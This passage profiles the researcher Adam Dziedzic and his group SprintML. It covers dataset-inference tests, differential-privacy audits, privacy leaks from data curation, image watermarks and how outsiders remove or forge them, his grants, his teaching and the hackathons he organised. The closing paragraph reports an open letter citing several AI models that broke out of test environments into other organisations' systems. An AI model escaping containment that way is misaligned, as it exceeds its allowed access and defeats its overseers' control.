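With this correction, the test gave the right answer for the blogger and for 16 subsets of the Pile at a threshold of 0.05, but the margins were thin. The highest p-value for data the model had trained on was 0.04, and the lowest for data it had not trained on was 0.06. Zhao and colleagues wrote that on the Pile, all the p-values for data not used in training were above 0.1, but four of the values they list are between 0.06 and 0.09.

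Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, criticised the synthetic approach as resource-intensive and said its held-out data still differed slightly from the suspect data. They found a kind of data for which anyone can make a held-out set that matches exactly. Web pages and code contain many random strings with a known format, such as shortened links, cryptocurrency addresses and hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from files. For each real string in the suspect set, they generated 127 fake ones by the same rules. All 128 are equally random to a model that never trained on the real one, so the real one should be equally likely to land at any position when the test ranks them. If the real strings cluster at certain positions, the model was probably trained on them.

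With 100 strings per set and a threshold of 0.01, the test identified every training subset they tried on three Pythia models and on OLMo, another open model. The largest p-value for these subsets was 0.003, while sets the models had not trained on gave values from 0.07 to 0.96. The result for text from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, is harder to understand. None of the six individual scores separated real from fake strings any better for training data than for unseen data, yet the combined test gave $p = 0.0001$. Combining scores can reveal patterns that don't show up in any single score, but the main results include no unseen StackExchange set to rule out an error.

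The fakes also have to be exact, because errors in upper and lower case alone led to false accusations. A bigger limitation is that novels and photographs contain no hashes. Rossi and colleagues showed that some other material can be adapted, for instance by changing the numbers in school maths problems, but this does not help most artists. Zhang's group had proposed that owners insert random strings into their work before publishing it. Rossi and colleagues replied that this is too late for models that already exist, and that companies could filter out the strings.

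The same strings can check a promise of differential privacy. If training satisfies the guarantee with parameter $\varepsilon$, the chance of correctly picking the real string out of $c$ candidates is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{c-1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

With 32 candidates and $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee limits an auditor's chance of picking correctly to 8%, compared with 3% for a blind guess. An auditor who picks correctly much more often has shown that the guarantee is false. Earlier audits had to plant test strings before training, which is rarely possible for a large model. No open language model had been pretrained with differential privacy, so the team tried the audit on models they had fine-tuned themselves.

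### How much of a collection a model used

Knowing whether a model was trained on someone's data may not settle a legal dispute, because American courts deciding fair use consider, among other things, how much of the work was taken. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate what share of a set of images a generator had trained on.

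They use a different type of generator to paraphrase each suspect image, which produces images the model cannot have trained on. Then they pass the originals through the same compression and decompression, so that both sets contain similar artefacts. The suspect set's scores should be a mixture of scores from training images and scores from unused images, and the program estimates the proportions. Suppose 20% of the paraphrased images have scores that training images almost never reach, but only 8% of the suspect images do. Then about 8/20, or 40%, of the suspect images were unused, and the model trained on the other 60%.

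With 1,000 images, the average error was 6 to 13 percentage points on four autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece as a language model builds a sentence. The method took 42.5 minutes, whereas an earlier one needed to train an imitation of the suspect model, which would take over 1,500 hours on one processor.

On the one diffusion model tested, the error was 22 to 28 points. If the true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, always guessing 50% would give an average error of 25 points, so those estimates are close to useless. The compression step did not help much. Łapacz and colleagues credit it with recovering most of the accuracy lost by using synthetic images, but it lowered the average error in only 4 of their 20 comparisons and raised it in all four on the diffusion model. They also left out sets that the model had not used. For those, they refer to the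 existing yes-or-no tests, which need a real held-out set. These include the test for autoregressive generators in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025), by Kowalczuk, Dubiński, Boenisch and Dziedzic.

### When private data only guides the selection

A model can reveal data it never trained on. A hospital might use a few hundred sensitive scans only to select similar images from a public collection, then train a model on the public images alone. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) showed that this does not keep the scans private.

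One common method gives each public image a score equal to its similarity to the closest private image. Someone with a candidate scan can calculate its similarity to the public images and check whether the published scores match. If the scan is more similar to a public image than that image's score, it cannot have been in the private set. The list of selected images also leaks information, though less precisely. The finished model can leak information too if an attacker first adds a few specially made images to the public collection.

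Another method averages the influence of all the private images, which hides each one better. It still leaks information about them when the private set is small, and having only a small private set is the main reason to use this kind of selection. Adding noise for differential privacy reduced the leaks, but Wahdany and colleagues did not determine how much the noise reduces the quality of the selection.

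### Tracing an image to its generator

The group also works on the reverse problem of finding out whether a particular model made a given image. This is useful to companies because generators trained on too many generated images get worse. At NeurIPS 2025, the group presented BitMark, which watermarks images from Infinity, an autoregressive generator that builds each picture out of bits. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*. During generation, BitMark slightly raises the chance that a bit differs from the one before it. The detector converts an image back into bits and counts the changes. In 10,000 pairs of neighbouring bits, about 5,000 should differ by chance. If 5,200 do, the odds of that happening without the watermark are roughly 1 in 30,000.

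The watermark is also radioactive, meaning it remains detectable in the output of other models trained on the marked images, even diffusion models. Anyone who marks their images before publishing them can therefore avoid the held-out problem, because they already know how often the pattern occurs by chance.

*SERUM* (Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2026) introduced a radioactive watermark for diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. SERUM mixes a fixed pattern into that starting noise, and a small trained detector later detects the pattern. Across unedited images and eight kinds of edit, including rotation, cropping and blur, it detected about 99.8% of marked images while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones. The best competing method detected about 98%.

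In independent tests of BitMark and three similar watermarks for autoregressive generators, Müller and colleagues found that outsiders could remove the marks in most cases with little damage to the image, and could also forge them onto real photographs.

In *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation*, Zhao, Kerner and colleagues (2026) detect a model's images without a watermark. Many autoregressive generators assemble images from a fixed list of number patterns, called a codebook. If a program converts a generated image back into numbers accurately enough, the numbers should lie very close to entries in the codebook, while those from a photograph or another model's image usually do not. The generator's own encoder can do this conversion, but it is often too inaccurate because its makers trained it on real photographs. Zhao and colleagues therefore retrained it on the generator's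 images. For a generator called RAR, this raised the detection rate against ImageNet photographs from 6% to 100%.

They tested the method on six generators, comparing each one's images with photographs and with the other generators' images. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected over 99% of the generator's images in every comparison except Infinity against photographs from the web, where it detected 85.6%. These figures use the best combination of signals for each generator. On Infinity, adding a second signal reduced detection against ImageNet photographs from 99.4% to zero.

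Edited images are harder. The results for RAR, again at 1% false alarms, improved a good deal when the encoder's training included edited images.

| Edit | Detected, standard training | Detected, trained on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 45.7% | 91.1% |
| Added noise | 60.4% | 87.8% |
| Brightness | 67.9% | 92.3% |
| Blur | 74.9% | 80.5% |
| Resizing | 88.5% | 98.4% |
| JPEG compression | 91.7% | 96.1% |
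| Colour saturation | 97.4% | 99.2% |

The method needs the generator's encoder, decoder and codebook. Anyone can get these for an open model, but only the company behind a closed model could run the test. Zhao and colleagues consider the risk of false accusations very low. That judgment is reasonable for a single disputed picture, but not for searching the web. If one image in a thousand came from the generator, a scan of a million would correctly flag about 1,000 images and wrongly flag about 10,000.

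## His present post, awards and public statements

Much of the provenance research came from SprintML, the group that Dziedzic and Franziska Boenisch have co-led since both joined CISPA in September 2023. The name is short for secure, private, robust, interpretable and trustworthy machine learning. On its homepage, SprintML advertises for doctoral students, postdocs and interns in areas including federated learning and model confidentiality.

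In his 2024 interview with Theobald, Dziedzic described two ways to do research. One is to master a method and apply it to whatever problems turn up, like a hammer to nails. The other, which he said SprintML follows, is to identify the main problems of the time and then look for solutions. His moves from databases to privacy and then to copyright fit the second approach. His work on dataset inference seems closer to the first, since he and his colleagues have applied it to encoders, language models and two kinds of image generator.

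### What tenure-track means

A tenure-track post has a fixed term and becomes permanent if the holder passes an evaluation. In its 2025 call for applicants, CISPA set the term at five years, with the evaluation in the fifth. If the same terms apply to Dziedzic, his evaluation is due between September 2027 and August 2028. The evaluation covers research, the ability to build and lead a group, outside funding and service to the scientific community. CISPA considers the permanent position equal to an endowed full professorship, and gives those who fail the evaluation one more year. During the tenure track, CISPA pays for three full-time researchers and asks for one course per semester.

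CISPA's staff page still listed Dziedzic as tenure-track faculty in November 2026. Other titles used for him can mislead: Theobald's 2024 profile calls him a "senior scientist", and SprintML's homepage calls both heads professors. Theobald (2021), in *First five CISPA faculty have successfully completed tenure track*, used "senior scientists 'for life'" for people who had passed the tenure evaluation, which Dziedzic had apparently not yet done. Tenure can come early, as it did for his colleague Sebastian Stich, who received it after three and a half years (Koltermann, 2025, *Dr. Sebastian Stich appointed tenured Faculty at CISPA*). Dziedzic will reach that point in spring 2027.

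### Grants

Outside funding counts towards tenure, and Dziedzic has won at least two grants in his own name. The first is from the German Research Foundation (DFG), which has funded his project "Protecting Creativity: Towards Safe Generative Models" since 2024. Boenisch is co-investigator, and the Polish partner is Tomasz Trzciński, a co-author of the B4B defence against encoder theft. The DFG's public entry, *Protecting Creativity*, does not state the amount.

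The project begins with how generative models memorize training data and when they expose it. Dziedzic then wants to develop tests that would let artists find out whether a company trained a model on their work, even if the model cannot reproduce it. He also wants tests that would let a company confirm or rule out that its model produced a harmful text or image. The last part covers defences against model theft and ways to prove ownership in court afterwards. He also plans an open-source library and teaching materials.

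The project's hypothesis is that the safety of generative models depends on how their developers handle training data. This is plainly true of copyright and privacy. It is less convincing for misleading or harmful content, which the project also counts as a safety problem, because a model can write a false news story without having trained on anything improper. The planned work on harmful content is to trace it to its source, which helps only after somebody has generated it.

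The second grant is a Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), a European Union funder of basic research, worth about €1.5 million over five years. It funds his project "DataProvenance4GenAI", which is about where the data in generative AI comes from and where it goes. CISPA announced the grant on 12 November 2026 in the press release *ERC Starting Grant for Adam Dziedzic* (idw, 2026). Boenisch has a separate ERC Starting Grant, also about €1.5 million, for protecting sensitive data in large models, which Theobald (2025) reported a year earlier in *Protecting Against Data Leaks in Large AI Models*.

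Dziedzic plans to develop new mathematical definitions of memorization and new ways to measure it, because existing methods run into limits as models and their training sets grow. He also wants to combine weak signals from many texts or images, as dataset inference does, and add watermarks where possible. The project also covers data radioactivity, which the release compares to the radioactive tracers doctors use to follow a substance through the body.

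According to the release, the work is meant to help with bias as well as copyright. Developers increasingly train new models on the output of old ones, which can reinforce biases. A mark that survives training would help them see when this is happening.

For this part of the plan, the group already has two radioactive watermarks for images, BitMark and SERUM, but the new marks will have to be harder to remove and forge than BitMark. For unmarked work already in training sets, the project has to rely on weak signals and will need a better way to find a fair held-out set.

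### Awards

Three of Dziedzic's eight listed awards are for a paper or a poster. The others are scholarships, travel awards and a distinction for reviewing. The table includes the awards in his April 2024 CV and a later prize that SprintML announced.

| Year | Award | For |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | Faculty scholarship, Warsaw University of Technology | Grades, renewed yearly |
| 2011–2012 | Rector's scholarship, same university | Achievements during his master's degree |
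| 2018 | Travel award, SIGMOD (databases) | Attending the conference |
| 2019 | Travel award, ICML (machine learning) | Attending the conference |
| 2022 | Highlighted paper, ICLR (machine learning) | Puzzles that make model theft more expensive |
| 2022 | Highlighted reviewer, ICLR | Reviewing other researchers' papers |
| 2023 | Best poster, ML in PL (Machine Learning in Poland) | B4B |
| 2024 | Best poster, ML in PL | Editing text in images from diffusion models |

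The two ICLR distinctions are the most selective. According to his CV, the paper was in the top 5% of those accepted and he was in the top 5% of reviewers. The posters were team efforts. The 2024 poster probably presented research on finding the parameters that control the written words in a generated picture, published at ICLR the following spring as *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, 2025). Boenisch and Dziedzic are among the paper's five authors.

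### Teaching

Dziedzic teaches at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. He began with a seminar on trustworthy machine learning in the winter of 2023–24 and added a lecture course on the same subject the next summer. Before that, he was a teaching assistant in Chicago, for five terms of database courses and one of deep learning, and in Warsaw, for a bioinformatics course.

He and Boenisch taught the lecture course together in 2025 and 2026. They posted recorded lectures for students to watch in advance and used class time for questions and tutorials (Dziedzic and Boenisch, 2026). The course closely follows the group's research, with sessions on model stealing, robustness, federated learning and data provenance, but also covers fairness, explainability, security and governance. The assignments included a membership inference attack and forging a watermark, which required students to break the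 kind of protection that Dziedzic and Boenisch design. The three best teams on each assignment presented their solutions in class.

The seminar is for students who have a good grade in machine learning. In the winter 2026–27 edition, Dziedzic (2026) has them discuss two recent papers in most weeks. Some students present, others prepare questions, and the rest take notes and look up questions the discussion leaves open. One of the papers on 30 October was about hiding invisible characters in documents so that their owner can check whether somebody fine-tuned a language model on them. Half of the grade is for a research project, in which each student designs a task for the lecture course or for a hackathon.

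### The hackathon championship

Dziedzic co-organised a hackathon, a timed programming contest for teams, in Warsaw in March 2024. It had 120 participants and tasks on model stealing and defences against it. The winners could intern at SprintML. A second hackathon in Poland followed.

Koltermann (2025) interviewed the group's two heads about what came next in *Behind the Scenes of the European Hackathon Championship*. Dziedzic said that CISPA's director was especially keen to do more than a single hackathon, and that this led to the idea of a Europe-wide championship. He also said that the interns from the Polish events had published a paper at ICLR, and that one of them had won the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence in China.

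The championship ran from November 2025 to July 2026, with regional rounds in Paris, Vienna, Stockholm, Munich, Barcelona and Warsaw. Teams of up to four had 24 hours for each round. They submitted their solutions to a server that compared them with everyone else's. Dziedzic and Boenisch developed the tasks with their own teams, and he told Koltermann that they look for parts of their research that suit a 24-hour sprint. He said the organisers act as mentors, brainstorm with the participants and even write code with them. This help is generous teaching, but it makes the results a less exact measure of what the teams could do alone.

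About 300 people took part, from undergraduates to doctoral students, and 17 teams reached the final in Saarland on 2 and 3 July 2026. Koltermann (2026) lists three of the tasks from the final in *Team from Sweden Takes the Title at the First CISPA European Cybersecurity*.

- Detect watermarks in text.
- Tell training data from AI-generated data.
- Reconstruct data in collaborative learning, much as a dishonest server can in federated learning.

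The six highest-scoring teams presented their work to a jury of CISPA researchers. SeeWeedZ, from Sweden, won €4,000, and two Polish teams came second and third. Dziedzic said afterwards that the participants had found "solutions we hadn't even considered ourselves". Koltermann's report does not describe these solutions, so whether they will be useful in research is unclear.

A second season seems to have begun. On 13 November 2026 Dziedzic told his seminar students there would be no class the following week, because "we organize the European Championship in Paris".

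### Interviews and talks

Dziedzic's longest public statement about his aims is the 2024 interview with Theobald. "My ultimate goal is that users of ML models can really trust them," he said, and he named privacy, confidentiality and robustness as the three pillars of the current work. By confidentiality he means protecting the model itself from being copied. He also worried about how much people reveal to chatbots, and called the security of that data one of his major research topics.

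His main interest in robustness was collaborative learning, which he compared to doctors consulting their colleagues. Instead of training a shared model from scratch, he planned for hospitals to jointly adapt a large, openly available pretrained model, with privacy guarantees for their patients' data. He warned that private data could leak between participants and that one participant's errors could spoil the joint predictions.

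In the same interview he said that models are "frequently stolen", either to avoid the cost of building one or to prepare further attacks. Theobald's profile contains no cases or figures to support this. His own experiments established that copying a model can be quick and cheap, but not how often it happens. In the 2025 interview with Koltermann, Boenisch described a hackathon task in which students query a model that the group has put online and try to build a copy. She said it lets them see that this can happen in the real world, but the task doesn't show how often it does.

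Dziedzic also told Theobald that dataset inference for encoders was a very promising way to protect models, because the training data can be read from a model like a signature. He had reason to be more cautious, because further training had hidden the signature in his own experiments.

His talks have followed his research. In 2018 he spoke about database layouts at Berkeley, Imperial College London and several companies, and in 2020 and 2021 about CaPC, the protocol that lets hospitals vote on an encrypted case. From 2022 his talks were usually titled "Is this model mine?" or a variant. He used one variant, about encoders, at the AI Safety Unconference during the 2022 NeurIPS conference and for a Vector Institute programme on managing AI risk. Judging by the title, he gave the safety audience his usual research talk. In 2023 Matt Faltyn interviewed him for a podcast on model stealing and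 defences. That year he also spoke on the same subject and joined a panel at a NeurIPS workshop on backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that an attacker plants in a model.

Dziedzic usually uses the word "safety" to refer to a specific set of problems. The summary of his DFG project defines it as preventing unintended harm, especially by protecting data and guarding against misleading or harmful content, and protecting models from illegitimate use. In the 2025 interview, he said more loosely that he and his students want to make AI "better, safer, and more trustworthy".

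In the announcement of his ERC grant, he said that "many weak clues can add up to strong evidence" and that the aim was reliable evidence with statistical guarantees. Weak clues add up in this way only if the held-out set is fair, as the false result for the blogger's posts showed. CISPA used AI to edit and translate the release, so the English wording may not be exactly his.

In these interviews and project summaries, Dziedzic takes no position on whether people could lose control of AI, whether developers should pause, or how governments should regulate it. He is also not among the 420 signatories of *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), who include two of his CISPA colleagues. The signatories asked developers to keep AI models that are capable of hacking disconnected from the internet at first, after several models had broken out of test environments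 and into other organisations' systems. His absence doesn't indicate his views, since he may not have seen the letter or may have had other reasons for not signing.
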